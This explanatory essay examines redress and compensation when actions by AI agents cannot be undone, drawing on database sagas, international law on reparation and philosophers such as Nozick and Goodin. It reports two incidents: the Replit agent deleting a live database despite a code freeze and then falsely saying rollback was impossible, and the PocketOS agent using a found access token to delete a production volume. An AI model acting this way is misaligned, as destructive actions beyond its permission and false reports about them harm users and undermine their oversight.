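# Compensation and redress when an AI action cannot be undone

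## What it means for an AI action to be irreversible, and what remedies remain

An action is irreversible when nobody can afterwards restore what it changed. People have always taken such actions, and courts have long had ways of dealing with them. AI changes the problem because software now takes many of these actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through other software, can delete files, pay invoices, cancel orders or reconfigure a server. Public bodies also use automated systems, many much simpler than an agent, to stop benefits or select families for investigation. Often someone can reverse the action. When nobody can, the person harmed has to rely on other remedies, such as damages from a court, an insurance payout, money from a fund or an apology. Whether any of these can substitute for reversal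 depends first on what was lost.

### Objecting before and objecting after

Contestation before an action gives the people affected a chance to object or refuse approval. A small example is a screen that makes a user type a database's name before deleting it, and a larger one is a hearing before a benefit stops. Contestation after an action is a challenge such as a complaint, an appeal or a lawsuit.

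Objections made before and after an AI action may involve the same facts and arguments, but they differ in what the objector gets by winning. Winning beforehand prevents the action. Winning afterwards can lead to reversal, which restores the very thing or state that the action changed, but only if the action was of a kind that allows it. A judge can declare that a company had no right to delete a customer's records, but cannot order the records back into existence. The customer then gets redress, which is anything that anyone does for a victim after the event, including public acknowledgement. Compensation is one kind of redress, and consists of money, goods or services that make up for a loss nobody has reversed.

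A death penalty case shows that a legal victory can come too late to undo the harm. Arizona authorities arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, and did not tell them of their right to contact their consulate. The state executed both in early 1999. Germany took the United States to the International Court of Justice and won in June 2001. A few weeks later, the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, noted the Court's view that when such a breach leads to a severe penalty, the fairness of the conviction must be reviewed. That review is valuable to a prisoner who is still alive, but the ruling came two years after the LaGrands were executed.

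### The act, the object and the effects on people

"Irreversible" can describe three different things, and accounts of AI accidents often slide between them.

"Irreversible" can describe the act itself. In this sense, an act is reversible if the system that carried it out has kept the earlier state and provides a way to restore it. Moving a file to the recycle bin is reversible, but sending an email to an outside address generally is not, because the sender cannot make the recipient forget the message and usually cannot delete it from their inbox.

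"Irreversible" can describe the object that the act removed or destroyed, such as a file, a sum of money or a house. Even when the act has no undo, someone may still be able to restore the object another way, perhaps from a copy on a different machine or from printouts.

"Irreversible" can also describe an action's effects on people. If a licensing office suspends a driver's licence by mistake and restores it a month later, it has undone the act. But if the driver lost a job in the meantime, restoring the licence does not undo the effects of that month. Returning a system to its earlier state cannot reverse lost time, missed chances, injury or death.

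Effects can outlast a perfect restoration, as they do for the driver. A log file that no one would ever have opened can also be permanently lost without harming anyone.

### Undo and the compensating transaction

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Until the transaction commits, meaning that it becomes final, the database can truly undo it by rolling it back, and to other users it will be as if nothing had happened.

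After a database transaction commits, other people may read the new data and act on it. Engineers then use a compensating transaction, a second action that offsets the first. *Sagas* (Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, 1987) applies this idea to database jobs too long to hold open as one transaction. It splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step Tᵢ a compensating step Cᵢ. If the job breaks off after step Tⱼ, the system runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁. In the paper's airline example, the system compensates for a reserved seat by subtracting one from the number of reservations. It must not restore the old number, since other passengers may have booked in between. Compensation leaves the database in an acceptable state, though not necessarily the one it started in.

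A refund can reverse a card charge without reversing its consequences. Suppose a shop wrongly takes $80 from an account holding $500. Before the refund arrives, a $450 rent payment bounces and the bank charges a $35 fee. Once the shop refunds the $80, the account holds $465, but the rent is still due and the landlord may think less of the tenant. A further payment of $35 would cover the fee, but the landlord's opinion is harder to repair.

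Legal compensation works like a compensating transaction and has the same weakness. It offsets an effect only if someone has identified that effect and found a way to offset it. Some steps cannot be offset, so careful designers put them last, after every check that could fail.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But on 18 July he posted that it had deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

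When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent gave the false answer that a rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone. He reported in a 19 July post, which appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

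Lemkin got his data back, and it had been recoverable all along. It is less clear what he lost. heise online reported that the app was only a demo, though it contained real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr's account also mentions 100 hours, but as the time spent building before the deletion, so the figure may overstate what was wasted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist (2025), offered a refund. The day before he posted about the deletion, Lemkin had reported $607.70 in extra charges. A refund can offset such charges exactly, but it doesn't make up for the lost hours.

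### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a version of the system meant for tests. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the volume, a virtual disk, that held the production database. The volume's backups were stored on it, so they were deleted too. This took nine seconds, and the newest remaining backup Crane could find was three months old.

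On Saturday morning people turned up at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

On Sunday the data turned out to be recoverable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agreed that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explained that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's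 screen. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Articles based only on Crane's first post are therefore wrong about the outcome.

Accounts also differ on how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, and Cooper spoke of a customer's AI that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane says nobody granted the agent anything. He had created the token to manage web domains, did not know it could delete volumes, and left it in a file where the agent found it. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token had the widest scope Railway offers. He adds that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's set-up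 process did not make the choice obvious; Crane denied that tokens could be narrowed at all. The two sides largely agree that PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach without knowing how powerful it was, and that Railway had made that an easy mistake.

The deletion shows why it helps to distinguish the three meanings. The act had no undo. Abdelwahab wrote that, until that week, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, although the same deletion through its website could be cancelled for 48 hours. The object was still recovered. The effects on people remained, since Sunday's recovery could not help anyone who had stood at a counter on Saturday. Crane had contacted lawyers by then, though contracts between software firms commonly limit what either side can claim.

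Data may also be called unrecoverable because nobody has looked hard enough for a copy. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same call to the same interface and deleted the wrong volume. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the resulting forum thread, does not mention an AI agent. The customer asked for any snapshot, even one from Railway's own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed. If Railway was keeping disaster backups for every customer, a copy may well have existed then too, though some technical difference may have ruled it out. But Crane's post also had millions of views, and most victims cannot count on that much attention.

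Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. If someone objects within two days of a deletion, the volume can now be restored as it was, which is nearly as good as objecting beforehand. Such a delay is probably the cheapest way to make an action reversible, but it works only if somebody notices in time and the system can delay the action, which is possible in storage but often not in a hospital ward.

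Deleted work cannot always be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of editing. If the raw footage survives, editors may be able to cut the season again, but they would have to repeat the work, and the result would be a new version, not the original.

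### Restitution first, then compensation, then satisfaction

International law has the clearest ranking of remedies for when restoration fails. Its rules bind states, not companies like Replit or Railway, and national courts often award money without first requiring restoration, but the reasoning behind the ranking still applies.

The international law rule on reparation goes back to *Case Concerning the Factory at Chorzów* (1928). Poland had taken the factory, in Upper Silesia, from two German companies in breach of a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that reparation must, as far as possible, remove all the consequences of the illegal act and put the injured party where it would probably have been otherwise. The wrongdoer should return what it took. If that is impossible, it should pay what the return would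 be worth, plus damages for any loss that neither return nor payment covers.

Both sides agreed that Poland could not give the factory back. The Court refused to limit what Poland owed to the factory's value on the day of the taking plus interest, which is what a lawful buyer would have owed. Outside narrow exceptions, Poland had no right to take this factory even for a fair price, and if it paid only that price, lawful and unlawful takings would cost the same. Paying money because the factory could not be returned did not turn the seizure into a purchase. Likewise, if a company's AI agent destroys something it had no right to touch, paying the value afterwards does not show that the company was free to destroy it.

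The International Law Commission included the ranking in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Article 34 lists three forms of reparation, which can be used alone or together. Restitution, under Article 35, means re-establishing the situation that existed before the wrongful act, which is close to reversal as defined above. A state is excused from restitution only to the extent that it is "materially impossible" or would impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit over compensation. Compensation, under Article 36, covers any remaining damage that can be assessed in money, including proven loss of profits. Satisfaction, under Article 37, addresses injury that the other two cannot make good, through an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, a formal apology or a similar act.

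Satisfaction exists as a remedy because a harm is different from a wrong. A harm is a setback a person suffers, while a wrong is a violation of that person's right. The wrong may still require a response after someone has paid for the harm in full.

According to the Commission's commentary, restitution is impossible when property has been destroyed, but not when it is merely legally or practically difficult, and the wrongdoer may have to make special efforts to provide it. By that standard, a screen that shows no backups is a reason to keep looking for them. The commentary also allows for partial restitution. On the Saturday, PocketOS had only the data from before a point three months earlier, which left compensation to cover the gap. By Sunday night nearly all the data had been restored, and the remaining loss to compensate was the weekend's disruption.

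Restitution comes before compensation only by default, and an injured state may usually choose money even where restitution is possible. Germany asked for money over the factory at Chorzów, and the Court called payment the most usual form of reparation. When an action cannot be undone, the injured party can no longer choose restitution instead of money.

### Three invented cases

Real incidents mix these strands together. Three invented cases pull them apart.

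In the records case, an agent tidying a shop's server deletes its order records, and no copy exists. The shop loses $40,000 because it cannot bill some of its customers and has to pay staff to reconstruct what they can. Nobody can undo the deletion or restore the original records, but the shop wanted them for the sake of its income, which a payment can replace.

In the photographs case, an agent freeing up storage deletes someone's only pictures of a dead parent. Technically, this is the same event as in the shop case: files were deleted and there is no copy. Restitution fails for the same reason. The next remedy, a sum equal to the value of what was lost, would come to very little, since the pictures had no price and nobody else would have wanted them.

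In the medicine case, an agent that manages deliveries for a pharmacy cancels one, and the patient dies. For some hours, the cancellation was the easiest of the three actions to reverse, because the medicine was still on the shelf and anyone who noticed could have reinstated the order. By the time anyone can challenge the cancellation, the patient is dead, and any payment will go to someone else.

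## Full compensation, and whether it would justify acting first and paying later

Suppose the company behind the agent in the records case pays the shop $40,000, exactly what the deletion cost it. The records are still gone, but the shop has as much money as it would have had with them. At first, the owner seems to have nothing left to complain about. If that is right, it is hard to see why anyone had to ask permission beforehand.

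In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a definition of full compensation that later writers still use. Something fully compensates a person for a loss if and only if it makes that person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He also put this in terms of indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of goods that a person finds equally satisfying. Full compensation leaves the victim on at least as high a curve as if the other person had never acted.

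Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, and Nozick admits that he ignores this general problem. He also leaves some narrower questions open. If the shop was already losing customers, the baseline could be where the business stood on the day of the deletion or where it was heading. The date of the comparison also matters, because a victim who has had time to recover may accept less after two years than on the first day. A rule that measured the loss at the date of payment would therefore make it cheaper to harm people.

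He does tentatively settle how much the victim has to do to limit the loss. The actor owes what a reasonably prudent victim would have lost. If a shop would lose $70,000 by doing nothing but only $40,000 by reconstructing its orders, the actor owes $40,000 whether or not the owner reconstructs them. The rule also assumes that the victim took reasonable precautions in advance. If a prudent shop would have kept a second copy elsewhere and could have restored it for $1,000, the actor owes only $1,000 to a shop that kept no copy and lost $40,000. So "full" compensation can leave a careless victim much worse off. Had PocketOS's data stayed lost, the parties would probably have argued at length about what backups a prudent customer keeps.

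### "No worse off" and "would not mind"

Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, finds two ideas in Nozick's definition. The "no worse off" reading concerns the victim's level of wellbeing, which other people can in principle measure. The "would not mind" reading concerns the victim's own preference, and requires that the victim be indifferent between no harm and harm with payment.

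For the shop, the two readings give nearly the same answer. An accountant can work out the $40,000, and an owner who kept the records only for the income has little reason to prefer them to the money. For the photographs, the readings can give different answers. Suppose the company pays $20,000 and a year later the owner is no worse off by any outside measure, such as income, health or reported satisfaction. The owner might still sincerely say that they would return the money at once to have the pictures back.

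The "no worse off" reading has trouble with wrongs that cause no loss, such as a trespass that leaves no trace, and with wrongs that leave the victim better off on balance. Wellbeing adds up across the parts of a life, so a gain in one part can cancel a violation in another. As Hayenhjelm points out, a rich actor could then do almost anything to a person who was poor enough, so long as it also paid for food, shelter and schooling. The "would not mind" reading partly avoids this, because people are seldom indifferent to being wronged, but it requires somebody to know what the victim would not mind.

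### Replacing the means or serving a different end

*Theories of compensation* (Goodin 2010, first published in 1989) treats compensation as a way of putting right what would otherwise count as a wrongful injury. As Hayenhjelm describes Goodin's account, compensation should be exactly equivalent to what the person lost. The actor can replace the lost thing with an equally good means to the same end or, if that is impossible, offer the means to a different end that leaves the person as well off overall.

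A payment of $40,000 serves the same purpose as the shop's records did, and the shop can still do what it planned with the income.

The photographs were a means of seeing and remembering a dead parent. Other pictures could serve the same end. A cousin may have some from the same holidays, and an old neighbour may have a video. If the company found these and paid to restore them, it would be offering same-end compensation, but only in part, because they show other moments. Beyond that, it can only offer something for a different end, such as enough money for the owner to take a year off work. The owner's life might then go as well as before overall, but the money would not help the owner see or remember the parent.

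In a second essay, which Chapman (1991) summarises in *Compensatory Justice*, Goodin argues that compensation protects people's expectations and the plans they have built on them. This may be why he prefers to replace the means where possible. The victim can continue an existing plan if a payment serves the same end, but otherwise has to make a new one. Elizabeth Anderson replied in the same volume that compensation can also meet basic needs and promote autonomy. The photographs suggest she is right that protecting plans is not the only purpose, since their owner could have lost something that mattered without having any plan for them.

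### The argument for acting first

The case for acting first and paying later has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some sum would leave the victim no worse off.
2. The actor pays that sum.
3. A person who is no worse off has no complaint.
4. So the actor did not need the victim's consent beforehand, and did not need to hear objections.

For some losses, no such sum exists, so the argument fails at its first premise. But suppose the sum does exist, as it seems to for the shop.

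Nozick asked whether people may cross one another's moral boundaries provided that they compensate the victim, but he then spent much of a long chapter restricting the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls his openness to the idea surprising, because he begins his book by declaring that there are things nobody may do to an individual. It suggests that he considered the idea because the rights he defends are meant to stop some people from sacrificing others for a wider benefit, and a fully compensated victim has, on balance, sacrificed nothing.

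Goodin denies that a society may do whatever it likes to people as long as it compensates them. He sorts policies into those that are permissible even without compensation, such as closing an unsanitary restaurant, those that are permissible only with it, and those that are impermissible even with it. If we accepted the argument for acting first and paying later, the last group would contain only policies whose harms no sum can cover.

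### Payment made and payment merely possible

The premise that the actor pays needs to be stated because a common test in economics leaves it out. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the people who gain from it could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay anything.

Suppose the company in the records case hosts the shop's server and wants to shut down an old system. Moving the shop's order records to a new system would cost $60,000, while deleting them would cost nothing. Deletion therefore saves the company $60,000 and costs the shop $40,000. The owner would have agreed to it for $40,000 or more.

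| What the company pays the shop | Company's net gain | Shop's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | −$40,000 |
| $40,000, full compensation | $20,000 | $0 |
| $50,000, an even split of the surplus | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The deletion passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if it creates more value than it destroys. It passes in all three rows, because the total gain is $20,000 whatever the company pays. The test doesn't determine whether the shop has a complaint, and in the top row the shop plainly has one.

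Goodin observes that the economists who measured policies this way relied on the moral force of compensation. But that force comes from actually paying, and a payment that someone could have made does nothing for the victim. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed define economic efficiency by whether the gainers from a change "could compensate" the losers. They concede in a footnote that unless compensation is paid, the change also redistributes wealth, and a return to the old position may then look efficient too. They also note that what people will pay for something depends on their wealth, so a sum of such amounts partly reflects who had money to begin with.

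A government might defend the Kaldor-Hicks test on the hope that gains and losses will even out over many decisions. That hope is reasonable for small losses spread across a population, but it does little for a shop that loses its records once and goes out of business.

Even when the law requires payment, the victim may not get it. Nozick points out that people who cross a boundary sometimes escape unidentified, and that they may owe more than they can pay. An owner who finds records missing may not know that an agent deleted them. If victims trace one deletion in four and are paid in full for it, the average payment for a $40,000 loss is $10,000. Anyone who promises to pay for any damage is therefore predicting that they will be identified and able to pay, and the victim bears the risk that this prediction is wrong.

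### Fear among people the action never reaches

Nozick sees the fear that some actions cause as a reason to prohibit them in advance, even if full payment is certain. If you heard that someone had slipped outside a house, broken an arm and collected $2,000, you might think them lucky. But if a man told you that he might break your arm next month, and that he would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid.

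The man's payment covers the broken arm, and he could perhaps add something for the victim's fear. But a general permission to break arms and pay would frighten everyone, including people who are never attacked and so would get nothing. It is unclear who should pay them, since their fear comes from the permission and not from any particular attacker. An attacker who announced his plans and offered to pay everyone the plans frightened would soon run out of money, and people would still worry about announcements they had not heard.

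Not all boundary crossings work this way. Nozick says he would not spend a month dreading that someone might take his car if he would be fully compensated, including for the inconvenience. The records case is closer to the car case. A shop owner who could count on full payment might find the prospect annoying, but probably wouldn't dread it. In the medicine case, by contrast, if a pharmacy could cancel deliveries and pay for the results, patients would call before every dose. Even the patients who turned out to be safe would have gone through the anxiety and the trouble of calling.

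Nozick acknowledges a puzzle in this argument. If the compensation is full, a broken arm plus the money is no worse than an unbroken arm, so it is not obvious why people would fear the attack. Yet they would be afraid even if the attacker promised $500 more than full compensation. Nozick answers that people fear one part of the package, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole. That seems true of people as they are. But he adds that if people who grew up with random arm-breaking learned not to fear it, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why societies ban it. The argument also assumes that having to pay would not by itself deter enough attacks to leave people unafraid.

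His discussion of risk extends the point and applies well to software. An act with a small enough chance of causing harm frightens nobody, but many such acts together may. If different people carry them out, no one person is responsible for the fear. Few patients would worry about one agent with a tiny chance of cancelling the wrong order. Patients might worry more if their pharmacy, bank, landlord and insurer all ran such agents, though no single company would have caused the added worry.

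### Who keeps the gain

Nozick's other main argument concerns fairness, and it applies even where nobody is afraid. Full compensation pays the victim the least they would have accepted, and the actor keeps the rest of the gain. In the table, the company would have broken even at $60,000 and the shop would have accepted $40,000, so any price in between would have left both better off. If the company deletes first and pays full compensation, it pays $40,000 and keeps the whole $20,000 surplus.

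If it had asked first, the two would have bargained. We can't say exactly what price they would have agreed on because, as Nozick notes, there is no accepted theory of the just price. An even split would have given the owner $50,000, and a patient owner who knew what the migration cost might have got $55,000. But there is no reason to think that every such bargain should settle at the best price for the buyer. An owner who has received $40,000 is no worse off than before, but can still complain of having lost the chance to share in a gain that depended on the owner's property.

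An obvious fix is to make the actor pay what the two sides would have agreed on, which Nozick calls market compensation. To set that amount, a court would have to estimate how much the company saved, the least the owner would have accepted, and how hard each would have bargained. Nozick thinks the best way to find the price is to let people negotiate, and that any other method would be inaccurate and cumbersome. Bargaining afterwards is no substitute, because the owner's main leverage was the power to refuse, which is lost once the records are gone.

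One could object that this matters only when the actor wants to use the victim's property, not when the damage is a side effect. If an agent deletes the records by accident, the deletion itself creates no surplus to share. Nozick rejects a version of this distinction because people can also buy and sell the right to impose side effects on others. The objection has some force against him, since an actor who makes an honest mistake is not trying to buy anything. But a company that saves $60,000 a year by running an agent without a confirmation step gains from the risk it puts on its customers' files, and full compensation again lets it keep all of that gain, less whatever it pays out for accidents.

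### Paying to override a person's will

In both of his arguments, Nozick objects to the missing consent because of its effects on other people's peace of mind or on the division of a surplus. Peter Railton made a more direct objection in a 1985 essay, which Hayenhjelm quotes. He wrote that if paying makes it legitimate to impose a risk, compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". The actor makes a decision that was the victim's to make, and treats the compensation as one of its expenses.

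Hayenhjelm illustrates this with a bully who keeps violating the same person's rights and pays in full each time. If full compensation justified acting first, the victim would never have a complaint. But the payments show only that the bully accepts the price, not that the bully respects those rights. She adds that repeated wrongs can lead victims to doubt their own worth and settle for less, so the price of harming them may fall.

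The objection is clearest when the victim ends up better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a right protects you only against a net loss, you have no right against interference that benefits you. Suppose an agent closes its user's gambling account without asking, and the user is richer within a month. No compensation is due because there is no loss, but the user can still reasonably object that the decision was not the agent's to make. So the general claim that a person who is no worse off has no complaint looks false. At most, such a person has no complaint about their level of wellbeing.

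A defender of acting first can use the "would not mind" reading to argue that the actor respected the victim's will by working out what the victim would have agreed to. People often act on this kind of judgment. For example, you may take your partner's umbrella when it is pouring because you know they would not mind. Hayenhjelm accepts that example but argues that preferences are not consent, even when they are perfectly known.

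One of her reasons is about timing. Consent comes before the act, whereas indifference between "no harm" and "harm with payment" compares two states, only one of which the victim can ever experience. Before the act, the victim has not yet made that comparison, so the actor has to guess the result. Guesses based on outside measures also tend to leave things out. A person may prefer the situation they already have even when another looks equally good on a balance sheet.

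Her other reason is that people are entitled to decide for themselves when their preferences are settled. She imagines a voter who has read about one candidate but not yet about the other, and who currently prefers the one she has read about. Nobody may take away her vote and cast it for that candidate because of this preference. The voter is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose, and to put off the choice until then. An AI agent that predicts what its user would approve raises the same difficulty. The prediction may be excellent and may save the user many tedious questions, but it is still a forecast of the user's decision. A user who has agreed to let the agent act on such forecasts is in a very different position from one who has not. Jason Lemkin had repeatedly told Replit's agent to change nothing, so his decision did not need to be predicted.

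A promise to pay does not give the actor permission either. Hayenhjelm thinks that compensation can sometimes put a wrong right afterwards, when it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. An actor who promises money in advance while intending to go ahead cannot be offering that kind of compensation. Money can still be useful beforehand as an inducement, which the person who bears the risk can accept or refuse.

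Treating a lost veto as one more loss to be compensated can leave the stronger party in control of the remedy. Nozick's theory of the state depends on a similar form of compensation. He imagines a powerful protection agency that stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights against its clients, and compensates them with protective services. Varden (2009), in *Nozick’s Reply to the Anarchist*, objects that, if the ban also covers outsiders whose methods were reliable, the stronger party replaces a person's procedure with its own. It then chooses how the weaker party must prove a complaint against it, and judges the result. A company makes a similar exchange when it replaces a confirmation step with a complaints form that it writes and reads itself, though the form may still be worth having.

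### When asking first costs too much

These objections would go too far if they ruled out every action taken without prior consent, because sometimes there is no way to ask. In a case of Joel Feinberg's that philosophers often discuss, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to survive. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, reports widespread agreement that the hiker acts permissibly, and reports that many rights theorists think the hiker then owes the owner for the damage. The hiker does act first and pay later, but the threat to the hiker's life justifies the break-in, and the payment only settles who bears its cost. Paying would not make it permissible to break in for a more comfortable night.

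Spafford challenges even the duty to pay when the actor is blameless. In one example, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends an email from a woman's account giving someone permission to do something, and that person does it in good faith, causing her a great loss. Spafford argues that it would be unfair to make the person who trusted the email bear the whole loss, and concludes that infringing a right does not automatically create a special duty to compensate. Others disagree, and rejecting that duty still leaves room for spreading the loss more widely. But if Spafford is right, someone who acts without real consent may sometimes have no special duty to compensate the victim. The victim would then have neither a veto nor a claim on the actor, though pay-later schemes usually assume that the victim has at least the claim.

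Outside emergencies, the best case for acting first rests on the time and expense of bargaining. Calabresi and Melamed gave lawyers the standard terms for discussing it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something you are entitled to must buy it from you at a price you accept, so you can refuse. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it by paying a value set by a court or another public body, even if you would have asked for more. The same thing can fall under both rules. A neighbour who wants your house needs your agreement, but the government can take it for a road and pay you its officially assessed value. Accepting the argument for acting first would mean replacing every property rule with a liability rule.

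Their main example is Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. The 100,000 residents of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each to make it a park, or $10 million in all. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all, so a sale would create $2 million of value. But each owner knows that the town needs every parcel, and so has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of that surplus. If enough of them do, the total asking price passes $10 million and there is no park. The buyers have a similar problem, because each can claim not to care about the park and hope that the others will pay. Under a liability rule, the owners can't block the park by holding out. An official body values the land, the town pays, and the park goes ahead.

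Another reason is that a driver cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone the car might hit, and a law that required it would end driving. Society therefore lets people drive and makes them pay for at least some of the harm they cause. But a thief knows what he is going to take and from whom, and could have made an offer. Calabresi and Melamed therefore would not let a thief simply pay for what he took, even if the police caught him every time. An official price only estimates what the thing was worth to its owner, so the thief's willingness to pay it does not show that he values the thing more. The law adds a penalty to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

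Such an estimate can miss part of what the shop's records are worth. Suppose the owner was about to sell the business and the buyer wanted the order history, making the records worth $75,000. If the company had asked first, the owner would have refused any offer up to its limit of $60,000, and the company would have moved the records instead. If the company deletes them first and pays an official value of $40,000, it gains, even though the deletion destroyed $15,000 more than it saved. Calabresi and Melamed similarly argue that an official valuation may seriously underpay landowners who have a sentimental attachment to their land. The owner of the photographs would do even worse, because the official value of the photographs would be close to zero.

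Legal economists still disagree about when to use liability rules and when to use property rules. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles contend that some forms of liability rule work better even when bargaining costs little, while several property scholars reply that the examples in those articles do not come from property law, where property rules should remain the default. Nozick, more cautious than the economists, allowed that acting first may be permissible when asking is impossible or very costly, as when the only person who could agree is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. But he excluded acts of a kind that people fear, and he did not think a marginal gain in efficiency was enough to justify acting first. He admitted that he had found no precise rule.

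AI agents share features of both cases. A company that decides to run an agent is somewhat like a person who decides to drive, because it knows that something may go wrong but not what or to whom. At the moment of a deletion, though, the position is closer to the thief's, because the command has to specify what it will delete. The software can stop there and prompt the owner for approval with very little inconvenience. Prompts before every trivial step would work less well, since people soon learn to click through them. The case for a property rule is therefore strongest for the few commands that are both destructive and easy to recognise in advance.

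Some of the people affected by an action may also be easier to reach than others. When the agent at PocketOS was about to delete the production database, a message to Jer Crane would have taken seconds, but nobody could have negotiated with all the people who would turn up at rental counters the next morning. If Crane had approved the deletion, redress afterwards would have been their only practical protection. He had not approved it, and asking him would probably have spared them as well.

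## Losses that money cannot make good

Money could make up for the shop's lost records. It cannot make up for some other losses, and the reasons vary. The victim may be dead. The lost thing may have mattered for itself rather than for what it could obtain. Years may have passed, or a relationship may have ended. The loss may belong to a group, so that paying each member misses part of it. A disaster may leave nobody able to pay, or nobody to receive the money. These reasons can overlap, but they differ in how much a payment can still achieve.

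### Death

In the medicine case, the money cannot reach the person who suffered the main loss. Broome (1978) makes this point in *Trying to Value a Life*, using an ordinary economic definition in which the value of a loss is the smallest sum that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. If the victim dies at once and can leave nothing to anyone, no finite sum is enough, because money is no use to a dead person. A payment to the patient's family compensates for their loss, not the patient's.

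Perhaps the dead can still benefit when others carry out their wishes. If the patient had wanted a daughter to finish university, the pharmacy could pay her fees. Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, accepts that this might partly compensate the victim, but doubts that it could make up for decades of happy life, since most of what people want from the future requires them to be alive.

### Means and constituents

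The photographs raise a different problem, because their owner is alive and can spend money. In *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, Page and Heyward (2017) distinguish two ways a thing can contribute to an end a person values. It can be a means, which is separate from the end and might be replaced by another means, or a constituent, which is part of the end itself.

One example is the caribou that some Inuit groups hunt. In a 2005 petition about climate change, Inuit groups raised the decline of the herds. The petition described hunting as a central part of Inuit life, with its own skills and knowledge, and as part of what makes these communities distinct. On that description, the hunt is part of the culture itself, so a supply of other food would not make up for losing it, as it would if caribou were only a source of food.

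The same thing can be a means for one person and a constituent for another. A river may supply one household with water and be the home of a god to the household next door. Page and Heyward suggest telling the two apart by listening to how people describe the thing. Someone who thinks of a piece of land as a sacred burial site can explain how it became sacred and tell the stories in which it appears, while someone who farms it can only explain what it is good for. This seems a sensible test, and the owner of the photographs would probably pass it easily. But it relies on honest answers, and a claimant who expects more money for a sacred site has a reason to exaggerate.

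When a constituent is gone, the only compensation left is the kind Goodin considers second-best, which serves some other end. Page and Heyward see no obvious way to make victims whole for some losses, such as the loss of an ancestral burial site.

Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, borrows a test from the philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes, under which a thing is irreplaceable if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. An ordinary umbrella is replaceable, since a new one keeps off the rain just as well. Madock argues that a homeland, like a person you love, is irreplaceable because even an exact duplicate would not have the same value.

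The loss of digital photographs is irreparable only if nobody kept a copy, since an exact copy would be just as good as the deleted files. A print that a parent had carried in a wallet for thirty years is different, because even a perfect reproduction would lack that history. Many of the things that AI agents can destroy are, like digital photographs, easy to protect beforehand by copying them, even when nothing can replace them afterwards.

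Madock cites a survey, which Goodin had discussed, of residents who might have had to make way for a third London airport. Eight per cent said they would not move for any price. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would have done, since people lose no money by refusing an imaginary offer and may refuse it in protest, but they do suggest that some people object to the offer itself. Madock thinks that offering someone money for the right to destroy her homeland can add to the harm, by treating the place as worth only what it would sell for.

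### Lost years and lost relationships

Karhu uses the cases of someone who has spent most of a lifetime in prison on a wrongful conviction and someone paralysed by an attacker as examples of harms that allow partial compensation. Both people can still enjoy money, but beyond a certain point there may be little more that anyone can do.

Lost time is hard to compensate because money can only improve the years that remain. Suppose an automated system wrongly flags a father as dangerous, and officials keep him from his daughter from when she is three until she is nine. The father could use a payment to take her on holiday, but that would not replace being there when she learned to read, which would have been part of bringing her up.

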